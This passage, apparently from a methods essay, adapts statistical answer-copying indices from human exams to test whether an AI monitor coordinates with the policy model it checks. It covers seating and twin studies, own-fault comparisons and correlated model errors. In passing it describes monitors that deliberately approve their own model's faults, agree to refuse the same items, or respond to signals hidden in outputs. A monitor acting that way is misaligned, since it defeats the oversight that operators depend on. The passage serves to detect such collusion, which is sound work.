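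To identify suspicious pairs, Levitt and Lin used each student's scores on the course's exams to predict how likely the student was to choose each option. They multiplied the probabilities for each pair, as GBT does, and subtracted the expected number of shared wrong answers from the actual number. Neighbouring pairs were about 62 times as likely as random pairs to rank in the top 0.1%, and about 12 times as likely to rank in the next 0.4%. About 18 students belonged to neighbouring pairs in these two groups, where less than one such pair would be expected by chance.

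Side-by-side pairs made up about 0.5% of the 22,791 possible pairs, so even a 62-fold excess implies that only about 7 of the 23 pairs in the top 0.1% were neighbours. The index provided strong evidence that neighbours as a group were copying, but accusing all 23 pairs would have meant accusing about 16 that had sat apart. The very highest scores were more reliable, as four of the six most extreme pairs were neighbours.

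Friends who sit together may make the same mistakes because they also study together, not because they copy. Levitt and Lin tested this explanation at the final exam. Students chose their seats as usual, expecting to take the exam there, and the researchers recorded who sat next to whom. The students then moved to randomly assigned seats before the exam began, so pairs who had chosen to sit together could no longer copy from each other. If studying together had caused the shared mistakes on the midterm, these pairs should still have shared mistakes on the final.

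On the final, students who had chosen adjacent seats before the move shared only 0.1 extra wrong answers, with a standard error of 0.2. This rules out an effect as large as the one on the midterm, even though the final's 80 questions gave more room for shared mistakes. Students who sat next to each other after the move also shared only about 0.1 extra wrong answers.

The final also had four supervisors instead of one, and two versions with the questions in different orders, so the results cannot show whether random seating alone would have stopped the copying. This matters less for the claim about studying together, because closer supervision would not remove what two friends had learned beforehand. A greater weakness is that the professor had sent two warnings before the final, so students who had copied from each other on the midterm may have stopped choosing adjacent seats.

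Levitt and Lin found some further support the following year, when they asked students whom they had studied with. Study partners were not overrepresented among the pairs with unusually many shared answers, right or wrong. However, on the 2012 final, pairs who had chosen adjacent seats were overrepresented among those with the most matching right answers, and so were pairs who had been assigned adjacent seats. Levitt and Lin suggest that shared study might explain the result for pairs who chose adjacent seats, and that a little remaining cheating might explain it for pairs who were assigned them.

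Confessions also provided some direct confirmation. The professor reported the six most suspicious pairs from an early version of the analysis, and four of the twelve students confessed before their hearing. The dean's office then cancelled the investigation under pressure from parents, so nobody established what the other eight had done.

*Investigating the existence of social networks in cheating behaviors in medical students* made a smaller check of the same kind. Its index, which used no seating information, flagged 151 pairs across many medical school exams. Seating plans were available for two of the courses with flagged pairs, and all seven flagged pairs in those courses had sat in adjacent seats.

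The Colombian exams provide weaker evidence on the same question. Romero and colleagues found that standardised conditional omega generally flagged fewer pairs where government staff supervised the exam than where schools supervised their own students. It also flagged far fewer in October, when only a third of the students took a given subject at the same time, than in May, when they all did. But the schools did not appear to have been assigned to the forms of supervision at random, and the May and October students came from different schools. The results also cannot independently establish both that the index works and that supervision works. As Romero and colleagues point out, someone who doubts the index can treat them as evidence for it, while someone who already trusts it can treat them as evidence for supervision.

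### Schools, twins and shared background

Levitt and Lin's result concerns friends on one course, but people can have much more in common than that. A dispute at the Medical University of South Carolina shows what can go wrong if an index ignores this. The Washington Post's *Great minds think alike* (2022) reports that identical twins who took their exams there in 2016 gave the same answer to 296 of 307 questions, including the same wrong answer to 54. A forensics company reported that two people were less likely to produce such similar tests independently than to win four consecutive Powerball lotteries.

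The university's honour council found that the twins had collaborated, but the twins won on appeal. They then sued for defamation, and a jury awarded them $1.5 million. Nancy Segal, a psychologist who studies twins, testified that the company should have taken into account that the two were twins. A null model for unrelated examinees could not provide the true probability for twins.

Omega and GBT already account for ability, so the question is whether twins choose the same wrong options more often than other pairs with the same scores. Segal told the newspaper that identical twins tend to give similar wrong answers. Allen measured on a large scale how often twins do this, but his data do not distinguish identical from fraternal twins.

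Allen assembled 4,486,908 pairs of examinees who had taken the same form of the ACT on the same day, and compared each pair with the norm group for its two scores. He identified 5,791 pairs of twins from matching surnames, birth dates, addresses, telephone numbers and schools. The table shows how many pairs per thousand had a p-value below 0.001, and the increase in odds after adjusting for other characteristics he recorded, such as gender, ethnicity, courses and grades.

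| Test | Few or no shared characteristics, per 1,000 | Same school, per 1,000 | Twins, per 1,000 | Adjusted odds, same school | Adjusted odds, twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 0.61 | 2.24 | 1.35 times | 2.7 times |
| Mathematics | 0.39 | 0.55 | 2.24 | 1.36 times | 4.0 times |
| Reading | 0.39 | 0.45 | 1.73 | 1.47 times | 3.4 times |
| Science | 0.43 | 0.60 | 1.73 | 1.65 times | 2.6 times |

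The pairs in the first column shared no recorded characteristics, except that some had the same school or test centre. Most of the rates are below one because the number of shared wrong answers is always a whole number, so the nearest available cut-off is usually stricter than one in a thousand.

Pairs from the same school were 35% to 65% more likely to show a one-in-a-thousand match. Allen found an increase of 37% to 72% even among pairs who took the test at different centres, so copying is not the reason. He suggests that shared teachers and lessons make students slightly more likely to choose the same wrong options. Taking the same courses and getting the same grades had a smaller and less consistent effect. Students with the same mathematics record had 26% higher odds of an unusual match in mathematics, but also 23% higher odds in science.

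The figures for twins are less certain. The rates amount to 13 pairs of twins each in English and mathematics, and 10 each in reading and science. The confidence interval for the adjusted odds in mathematics runs from 2.3 to 6.9.

Nearly all the twins took the test at the same centre, so some may have copied from each other. Only 136 pairs used different centres. If 2 in 1,000 such pairs showed a one-in-a-thousand match, we would expect 0.3 matches among the 136, too few to estimate a rate. Allen could still compare their average similarity. In English, being twins added 0.31 standard deviations across all twin pairs but 0.12 (standard error 0.09) among those at different centres. The effect was also smaller in mathematics and reading, but larger in science. Copying might explain some of the drop, but so might chance, or whatever led those twins to use different centres.

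Allen proposes using the twin results as an upper bound on how much agreement shared background can produce. Twins' odds of a one-in-a-thousand match were 4.1 to 5.9 times those of pairs with few or no characteristics in common. Any copying among the twins would make this bound too high. It could also be too low, because some honest twins may have been excluded. Before the analysis, Allen removed about 3 in 10,000 pairs because they had sat at the same centre and agreed suspiciously often, usually on more than one of the tests. And if identical twins agree more than fraternal ones, the rate for both groups combined understates how often identical twins would be flagged.

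His results also show why an analyst should examine the extremes directly instead of relying on averages. Pairs in which both examinees were Hispanic had slightly lower average similarity than other pairs, but their odds of a one-in-a-thousand match were 72% to 121% higher. Among pairs at different centres, the increase was only 23% to 71%, and it was statistically significant only in mathematics. A check of average similarity would have suggested that these pairs were less likely than others to raise false alarms.

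Even with these uncertainties, shared background among humans seems to increase false alarms only modestly. At a threshold of 10 in 10,000, an index would flag 5 or 6 of every 10,000 pairs from the same school and about 20 of every 10,000 pairs of twins. Allen concludes that a detection system that accounts only for examinees' scores needs little change, though he recommends taking the comparison pairs from the same school.

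## Choosing which AI outputs to compare

An answer-copying index can treat any sign of influence as suspicious because exam candidates should not see each other's answers. But a monitor has to read the policy model's output to check it, so some dependence between the two is expected.

In an invented example, a policy model answers 100 multiple-choice questions and explains its reasoning, and a monitor reads each answer before giving its own. The monitor would have matched about 70 of the answers working alone, but reading the explanations raises that to 85. If the match probability is 0.7 on every question, the standard deviation is 4.6, so 85 matches is 3.3 standard deviations above the expected 70. The index would correctly show that the monitor's answers depend on the policy model's, but the operator already knew that.

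The problem is worse with most monitors because they can only approve or reject. The policy model in effect marks every item "acceptable" by submitting it, so the number of matches equals the number of approvals. A monitor that approves 90 sound outputs gets the same count as one that approves 90 faulty ones.

An analyst therefore has to find outputs on which extra agreement would be a reason for concern. There are three ways to do this.

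| Design | Items | Respondents | Match | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate answering | Fixed questions | Two instances that cannot see each other's answers | Both choose the same option | The answers are independent, given ability and item |
| Parallel judging | Outputs from a policy model | Two monitors | Both give the same verdict | The verdicts are independent, given each monitor's accuracy and the difficulty of each output |
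| Own-fault comparison | Faulty outputs from the monitor's own model and from unrelated models | One monitor | The monitor approves a faulty output (a miss) | The monitor misses equally difficult faults from both sources equally often |

Separate answering and parallel judging each produce two answer sheets, so omega and GBT apply directly. The own-fault comparison produces only one answer sheet, so it requires comparing miss rates instead.

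Mohsin and Rahman give a rule that applies to all three. A difference between two groups of agents can be attributed to one variable only if the groups are otherwise the same, except for what the agents write as a result of that variable. Here the variable is coordination, and most of the work is removing the other differences.

### Separate answering

This design is the closest to an exam. The analyst gives the policy model and the monitor the same questions in separate sessions and counts how often they choose the same option. This tests whether the two instances agree more than they should when neither has read the other's work.

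*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyses models' repeated answers to graduate-level science questions with four options and competition mathematics questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. In an exploratory check, the two smaller of three Claude models chose the same wrong answers as GPT more often than each model's overall answer frequencies would predict. The GPT and Claude models came from different companies and answered separately, so an analyst using those frequencies as the null model would have flagged models that were not coordinating.

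Hiding the other respondent's answer does not make two instances of the same model independent either. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model retry questions about medical images that it had answered wrongly, without seeing its earlier answers. In more than three-quarters of cases, it gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one.

The main weakness of separate answering is that neither instance is monitoring anything. Two instances might have no reason to coordinate on science questions but a strong reason to do so when one is checking the other's code. The analyst can make the test more like the real task by asking both instances whether a piece of code contains a bug, but the policy model still isn't defending its own work.

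### Parallel judging

In this design, two monitors read the same outputs and the analyst compares their verdicts. It is no longer a problem that the monitors read the policy model's work, because the index compares them with each other rather than with the policy model. This shows whether a second monitor's approval adds an independent check.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers, with three language-model judges. All four rated the same essays, chatbot replies and other texts against the same criteria. On Jev's 84 most confident errors on graded criteria, 242 of the other judges' 252 verdicts (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer.

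The baseline for comparison was how often each judge gave that same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human rating. It predicted that 50.3% of the verdicts would repeat Jev's error. The calculation resembles the K-index with Jev as the source, but the K-index estimates chance agreement from other examinees on the same items, whereas this baseline uses the same judge on other items. The baseline therefore accounts for judges who are harsh in general, but not for individual items that mislead every judge.

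Jev's most confident errors were also an extreme sample. Across all its errors, the repetition rate exceeded the baseline by 19 to 34 points on six of the seven sets of graded items, and by 9 points on the seventh. There is no evidence in the study that the judges were coordinating, so even these smaller excesses show how badly a baseline that assumes independence can mislead.

Differences in difficulty can increase the number of faults that two monitors both miss, even when the monitors have no particular weakness in common. Suppose two monitors independently judge 200 faulty outputs, and one misses 30% of the faults while the other misses 20%. If every fault were equally difficult, we would expect them to miss about 12 of the same faults. Now suppose half the faults are hard, with miss rates of 50% and 35%, and half are easy, with miss rates of 10% and 5%. The overall miss rates are still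 30% and 20%, but the expected number of shared misses is now 18. The analyst therefore needs a match probability for each output as well as an accuracy for each monitor.

Parallel judging also cannot show whom a monitor is coordinating with. If both monitors respond to a signal in the policy model's output, their verdicts will match more often even though they exchanged no information. A persuasive but innocent explanation in the output could have the same effect.

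### The own-fault comparison

An operator who uses the same model to do the work and to check it will mainly want to know whether the monitor lets that model's faults through. Gorbett and colleagues had two models judge fixed claims, but they point out that errors may be more strongly correlated when one model judges another's outputs.

The analyst collects outputs that are known to be faulty, some from the monitor's own model and some from unrelated models, and counts how many from each group the monitor approves. Suppose the monitor approves 60 of 200 faulty outputs from unrelated models (30%) and 84 of 200 from its own model (42%).

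If the null hypothesis is true, both groups have the same miss rate, and the best estimate of it is 144 out of 400, or 0.36. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.36 × 0.64 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.048

The observed difference is 0.12, or 2.5 standard errors. If the null hypothesis were true, a difference at least this large in this direction would occur about six times in a thousand.

That is fairly strong evidence that the miss rates differ, but not evidence of coordination. Suppose the monitor has blind spots, meaning kinds of fault it usually misses. It misses 90% of the faults in its blind spots and 10% of all others, whoever produced them.

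| Kind of fault | From unrelated models | Missed | From its own model | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the monitor's blind spots | 50 | 45 | 80 | 72 |
| Other | 150 | 15 | 120 | 12 |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 200 | 84 |

The totals are the same as in the example, although this monitor treats every output alike and cannot tell which model wrote it. The only difference is that more of its own model's faults fall in its blind spots. The totals would also be the same for a monitor that could recognise faults from both sources equally well but deliberately approved 24 of those it recognised in its own model's outputs.

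The blind-spot explanation is plausible because a model that fails to notice a mistake while writing may well fail to notice it while checking. Many such mistakes are also specific to one model. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B consistently made the same error, only 9.6% led Llama3.1-70B, a larger model from another family, to make that error consistently.

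### Matching the faults

Some faults may be easier to catch regardless of which model is the monitor. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well models check advanced mathematics, found that all three verifiers caught errors more easily when they came from the weakest of the three models. If the unrelated models in an own-fault comparison are weaker than the monitor's own model, their faults will probably be easier to catch, and that alone will produce a gap in catch rates.

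*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The study took correct records of AI agents working with patient data and put a single fault into a copy of each, such as a dose ten times too large or a skipped laboratory check. The share of faults that judges caught was 10 percentage points lower in records from their own model family than in records from other families, close to the gap in the invented example. The study's gap disappeared once the analysis accounted for the type of fault.

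A closer match compares faulty answers to the same question. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) had each judge choose between its own inferior answer and a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer and measured how much the judge's preference changed. On average, this comparison removed 89.6% of what earlier methods had counted as preference for the judge's own answers.

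Two inferior answers can be inferior for different reasons, and one may be more convincing than the other. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were consistent with the main ones but less precise, because fewer replacements qualified.

Another approach is to check whether a model's faults are also hard for other monitors to catch. Jin and colleagues had six models judge every wrong answer produced by all six, for 122,364 judgements. Their regression controlled for how lenient each judge was and how easy each model's errors were to accept. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors, but the study did not identify the cause.

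In the invented example, if a monitor from an unrelated model misses 41% of the first group's "own" faults and 29% of the others, the "own" faults are harder to detect. If it misses about 30% of both, the gap is specific to the original monitor, which narrows the explanation to coordination, shared blind spots or some other affinity with its own model's work.

Inserting identical faults into every model's outputs, much as Ghafouri did, removes most differences in difficulty. Inserted faults can show whether a monitor is lenient towards work in its own model's style, but the policy model does not choose them, so it has no opportunity to signal their presence to the monitor. Testing whether the two coordinate over particular faults therefore requires the policy model to produce the faults itself, which brings back the problem of blind spots.

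The analyst should also include correct outputs from both sources. Suppose the monitor rejects 70% of the unrelated models' faulty outputs and 20% of their correct ones, but only 58% and 8% of its own model's. For both sources, it is 50 percentage points more likely to reject a faulty output than a correct one. It is no worse at telling faulty outputs from correct ones when they come from its own model, but it rejects that model's outputs less often overall. This doesn't rule out coordination, since a monitor that had agreed to treat its own model's outputs more leniently would show the same pattern.

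Ghafouri's results show why miss rates need this check. Judges who saw only an agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct records and were no more likely to flag a faulty record than its correct counterpart. Their miss rate alone would have made them look moderately effective.

Two further choices affect the comparison:

- **Which models count as unrelated.** Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compare miss rates in much the same way, and exclude models from the judge's own family from the comparison group. Including them could hide a gap, because a judge may also be lenient towards its relatives. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) separates self, same-family and cross-family checking, which is a useful scheme, but it places a base Llama 3 model and its further-trained version in different families. For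 an own-fault comparison they are too closely related. Pombal and colleagues add that most models are probably related to some degree, through similar training data or training on each other's outputs.

- **Whether the monitor knows who wrote each output.** It normally shouldn't, because labels naming the author can bias a judge's verdict by themselves, as *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports. An analyst can also study the effect of apparent authorship directly by presenting the same error either as the model's own or as someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) did this and found that most models corrected errors from an outside source that they left alone in their own output. Because the error is the same in both conditions, its difficulty cannot explain the difference.

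### Coding outputs as answers

Before computing an index, the analyst has to sort every response into a fixed set of categories. The simplest method is to have the monitors choose from a fixed list of options. Approve-or-reject verdicts are easy to code, but two monitors that miss the same fault always match, because both approve the output. Ghafouri's judges also reported which step had failed and what type of fault it was. With that information, an analyst could distinguish monitors that wrongly flag the same step from monitors that only agree on rejecting the output.

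The order of the options can also cause matches. Ding found that some of the models' apparent consistency on four-option questions came from the position of the options. Two instances that tend to pick the first option when unsure will match on wrong answers even if they have nothing else in common. Shuffling the options separately for each instance and comparing answers by content rather than letter removes this source of matches.

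Graded scores contain more information than approvals but are harder to match. If monitors score outputs from 1 to 5, the analyst can treat each score as a separate option, but then 4 and 5 count as no closer than 1 and 5. Converting scores to approvals avoids this but makes the result depend on the cut-off. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, pairs of models both accepted 30.2% of false claims at their ordinary cut-offs. This fell to 13.3% after the researchers adjusted the cut-offs so that each model accepted only as many claims as a more accurate classifier did.

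Even rounding can determine which answers count as wrong. In one set of essays that Rao and Callison-Burch used, 46.8% of the average human ratings fell exactly halfway between two levels. One judge appeared to score essays almost half a level too low when the researchers rounded these ratings up, but its average error was practically zero when they rounded down. An analyst should choose the cut-offs and the rounding rule before looking at any pair's agreement.

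A person or another model has to code free-text answers, because exact string matching would treat "left lung" and "the left lung" as different. Jin and colleagues used a model that accepted clear synonyms. They gave it only the question, the reference answer and the response, without the verifier's verdict or the name of the model that wrote the response. An expert independently coded 100 responses and agreed with the model on 98.

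That procedure sorted answers into right and wrong. An answer-copying index also requires identifying which wrong answers are the same. Broad categories can make unrelated mistakes count as matches, as happens when the coder puts every unusual response into "other". It is safer to treat responses in that category as different unless the coder has compared them directly and found them the same. The coder should also not know which pairs are suspected, and should preferably not be another instance of the model being tested.

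Some responses will be refusals or unusable. Rao and Callison-Burch left these out of their calculations. Excluding them avoids counting shared refusals as shared mistakes, but it would also hide an arrangement between two monitors to refuse the same items, so an analyst should report refusals separately.

### Choosing informative items

A shared wrong answer is usually stronger evidence of copying than a shared right one because wrong answers are rarer. In the earlier example, the copier takes each answer with probability 0.3. At that rate, a match on a correct answer that the copier would have chosen 95% of the time without copying multiplies the odds of copying by 1.02, while a match on an error that it would have made only 2% of the time multiplies them by about 16.

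A common error is much weaker evidence. If 60% of instances make it, a match multiplies the odds by only 1.2. Questions with a single tempting wrong answer are therefore poor choices, even if models often get them wrong. Questions whose errors scatter across many answers are better, which is one advantage of Ding's mathematics questions over those with four options.

Items that every instance gets right don't change the score, because they raise the expected and observed numbers of matches equally and add no variance.

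It is better to leave out items that everyone answers correctly, because they can distort a pair's score if the estimate of their match probability, π, is slightly off. On the earlier 40-item test, independent pairs average 22 matches with a standard deviation of 2.72. If the test had 100 more items that everyone answers correctly, and the analyst estimated π as 0.97 on those items instead of 1, the expected number of matches would be three too low. A pair with exactly average agreement on the original items would then score 0.9 standard deviations above expectation.

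The same applies to the own-fault comparison, because faults that all monitors catch, or that all miss, cannot show a difference between sources. In all three designs, the analyst should use other instances' answers to choose the items before testing the suspected pair. Choosing them afterwards, for instance by keeping the questions on which that pair made the same mistakes, would create the agreement that the test is supposed to measure.

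## How much agreement shared training produces

Shared background only modestly increases an answer-copying index's false alarms among human examinees, even for twins. AI models have far more in common than human examinees do. Two models with no way to communicate still choose the same wrong answer much more often than a simple chance calculation predicts. The excess is largest for closely related models, and a policy model and a monitor with the same weights are as closely related as two models can be.

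### Wrong answers that separate models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured both-wrong agreement, which is how often two respondents choose the same wrong answer on items that both get wrong. It used models' published answers on two leaderboards, Stanford University's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the Hugging Face questions had ten options, and the HELM questions had four.

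| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Both-wrong agreement if models picked wrong options at random | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Average both-wrong agreement | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Pairs that agreed more than chance | 100% | 97.5% |

Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which adds vision to a related language model, had a both-wrong agreement of 0.97. A Google model and a model from the company Writer had 0.9987. The Google and Writer models both missed about 22% of the questions, roughly 3,000, and gave different wrong answers to only about four of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, so an analyst cannot rely on company names to tell which models are related.

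On HELM, how often two models gave the same wrong answer depended more on their accuracy than on whether they came from the same company. In the paper's regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both missed. If both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure would be 74%. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. More capable models make fewer mistakes, but when two of them miss the same question, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer.

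Later studies have found the same pattern in newer models. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure describes all the models that missed a question rather than pairs, so it may not be directly comparable with the 60% on HELM. They also grouped models by how often they gave the same answer, and Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. That grouping counted right answers too, which makes any two accurate models look alike.

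AI judges share errors as well. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, and each was right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they erred on exactly the same items. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. For comparison, two small judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39.

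In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges on a panel were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the total. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges wrongly answered "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5% of items. A shared preference for one label can therefore produce a lot of agreement even if the judges share no detailed misconceptions.

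Forecasting is one of the few areas where agreement among models can be compared with agreement among people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

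Mistakes in the answer key can also look like shared errors. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. This problem grows as models improve. Suppose two models independently err on 5% of two-option items, but the key is wrong on 3% of items. Each model will appear wrong on 7.7% of items, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.33. Key mistakes could explain some of the correlation among the most accurate judges. An analyst should check the key on any item that nearly every model misses before counting those answers as shared errors.

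### A false alarm in numbers

Suppose an analyst tests two models on four-option questions and finds 60 that both got wrong. If each model had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would choose the same one with probability 1/3, so the expected number of matches would be 20. The standard deviation would be √(60 × 1/3 × 2/3), or about 3.65.

An ordinary pair of HELM models, with a both-wrong agreement of 0.60, would match on 36 of the 60 questions, which is 4.4 standard deviations above expectation. The exact p-value is about one in 48,000. On a human exam, this would be strong evidence of copying if an invigilator had already reported the pair, but here two typical models would produce it without any contact.

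Flagging pairs with p-values below 0.001 would require at least 33 matches. About 82% of pairs with a true match probability of 0.60 would reach that threshold, instead of the intended 0.1%. At a 5% threshold, over 99% would be flagged. More data makes the problem worse, because the expected excess of matches grows in proportion to the number of items, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. With 200 shared errors, practically every such pair would be flagged even at the 0.1% threshold.

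Bradley ran essentially this test on the 37 models. Each of the 666 pairs had at least 994 questions that both models got wrong. The median pair scored 13.15 standard deviations above expectation, and even the least similar pair scored 2.97 (p ≈ 0.0015).

Wrong options are rarely equally likely to be chosen. Bradley asked GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions 1,200 times each, with the passage removed and the options in random order. On three of the questions, GPT-4o chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. On at least one of those three, it still strongly favoured that answer when Bradley showed it only the options.

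### Why an ability score is not enough

Omega and GBT avoid this false alarm for an average pair because they estimate each option's popularity from other respondents. In the example, the expected count would rise from 20 to about 36, so the average pair would no longer stand out.

They do not avoid it for a closely related pair. The two Llama models, with a both-wrong agreement of 0.97, would match on about 58 of the 60 questions, which is 5.8 standard deviations above the new expectation of 36.

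A single ability score cannot represent a model's misconceptions. Suppose all the models have the same ability, but half learned from one collection of text and half from another, and the two collections contain different errors. On each of 60 questions that all the models miss, those trained on the first collection give one wrong answer and those trained on the second give another. An index would put the match probability at one half and predict 30 matches for each pair. In fact, two models would match on all 60 questions if they were trained on the same collection and on none if they were not. The prediction is right on average over all pairs but off by 30 matches for every individual pair.

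Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much the result depends on the null model. They reanalysed answers from both leaderboards with item response models, which predict each answer from a model's ability and the item's properties. Large correlations between models remained when they accounted only for ability. When they also let each answer option have its own difficulty, the correlations shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative.

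This could mean that most of the apparent dependence came from differences in question difficulty. But Jo and colleagues also found that the choice of models used to estimate difficulty could hide dependence. When they fitted the item response model only to OpenAI's models on HELM, those models appeared almost uncorrelated, although they probably share much of their design and training. Questions that all of them missed looked hard. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies, some of which got those questions right.

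Adjusting for item difficulty estimated from much weaker models does not help either. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each item was for small open-weight judges, the average error correlation between frontier judges on one dataset barely changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. Apparently, different items mislead strong and weak models.

Adding more dimensions of ability does not solve the problem, because a flexible enough null model can explain any agreement. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of right and wrong answers among m models, there is a null model with at most 2ᵐ types of item under which the answers are conditionally independent. This works because each type can represent one exact combination of models that answer correctly. Suppose two monitors agreed to approve certain faulty outputs, and the analyst fitted a very flexible model to a panel that included both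 monitors. The test could then miss the coordination, because the model could class those outputs as a type that both monitors happen to find difficult.

Other recent work has adapted response models to AI. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, fitted the nominal response model, the one behind omega, to 189 language models and 31,554 questions. They found three ways in which language models depart from it:

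- Some models concentrate their probability on one option much more than others do, even when they rank the options in the same order.
- Models have preferences for particular positions, such as the first option, whatever the option says.
- On questions that are too hard for them, models fall back on guessing habits that differ from model to model.

Fei and colleagues added parameters for each of these. Leaving out the guessing habits, the probability that a model with ability θ picks option v is proportional to

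exp(s(ξᵥ + λᵥθ + δᵥ))

where ξᵥ and λᵥ are the option's intercept and slope, as before, s is how sharply the model concentrates its probability, and δᵥ is its preference for the position in which v appears. The extended model predicted the option that a model would favour on held-out questions 70.7% of the time, compared with 67.0% for the standard nominal response model.

This would make a better starting point for omega or GBT than the version built for people. It may also need fewer respondents. Fei and colleagues got useful estimates from as few as five language models, partly because they recorded each model's probability for every option instead of a single answer. But they tested those estimates by predicting right and wrong answers, not by looking for excess agreement between pairs. The extra parameters describe habits that apply to every question, so two models that learned the same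 false claim about Saturn would still match more often than the formula predicts.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for such leftover dependence among 24 models that answered 500 questions. The largest pattern beyond overall skill came from preferences for particular answer letters, and most of it depended on one small model that answered "A" 81% of the time. Ali then moved the options to different letters and counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four arrangements. With this scoring, a statistical model based only on skill explained the data fairly well, with a marginal excess left. The two pairs with the highest leftover correlations, out of 276, were successive releases of the same model: Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini, and Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B.

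Ali's data recorded only whether each answer was right, so the test could not detect two models choosing the same wrong option. Even so, the skill-only model worked worst for near-duplicates, the case that matters most when a developer uses one model to monitor a closely related one.

Shared training breaks the assumption that different models' answers to the same item are independent. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) tested whether benchmark questions were independent after accounting for ability. On the HellaSwag benchmark, the average leftover correlation between two questions was 0.004, and only about 1% of question pairs exceeded 0.20. This supports the separate assumption that matches on different items are independent, but it does not show that models answer the same item independently.

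### From correlated errors to shared misses

For monitors that only approve or reject, there is a simple formula for how often two of them will approve the same fault. Gorbett and colleagues call this false agreement. If the monitors miss faults at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the overlap that correlation adds. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, so it holds whatever causes the correlation.

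The three frontier judges have error rates of 8% and an error correlation of 0.56. If their errors were independent, two of them would both be wrong on 0.08², or 0.64%, of items. The correlation adds 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92, or 4.12%. The total is 4.8% of items, which is 7.4 times the rate expected under independence and close to the 7.7 times that Hossain and colleagues measured. When errors are rare, independent errors seldom coincide, so nearly all shared errors come from correlation.

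Using a monitor from a different model family is an obvious way to reduce ρ. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families on five datasets. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to judge whether a claim was true from each model's internal activations rather than its written answers.

| Type of probe | Pairing | Error correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
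| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

With mass-mean probes, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation by more than a quarter but false agreement by less than a tenth. With logistic probes, false agreement rose slightly. Part of the explanation is that correlation accounted for only about half of false agreement, and changing the family affects the other half only if it also changes accuracy. Some families had only one model, and those models were less accurate than average, which raised the cross-family figures. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, the mass-mean reduction was still only about one percentage point, while individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Which two models are paired therefore matters much more than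 whether they come from different families.

The formula also shows how far wrong a test can go by assuming independence. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of 200 faulty outputs. If they were independent, they would both miss about 8, with a standard deviation of 2.8. With a correlation of 0.36, they would both miss about 20, which is 4.2 standard deviations above expectation. With a correlation of 0.26, they would both miss about 16, still 3 standard deviations above, so an analyst who switched to a monitor from another family but still assumed independence would get a false alarm.

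The highest possible correlation between two monitors' misses depends on their error rates, so an analyst should not apply one pair's correlation to another pair without checking those rates. If one monitor misses 10% of faults and the other misses 5%, the correlation cannot exceed 0.69, even if the first monitor misses every fault the second misses.

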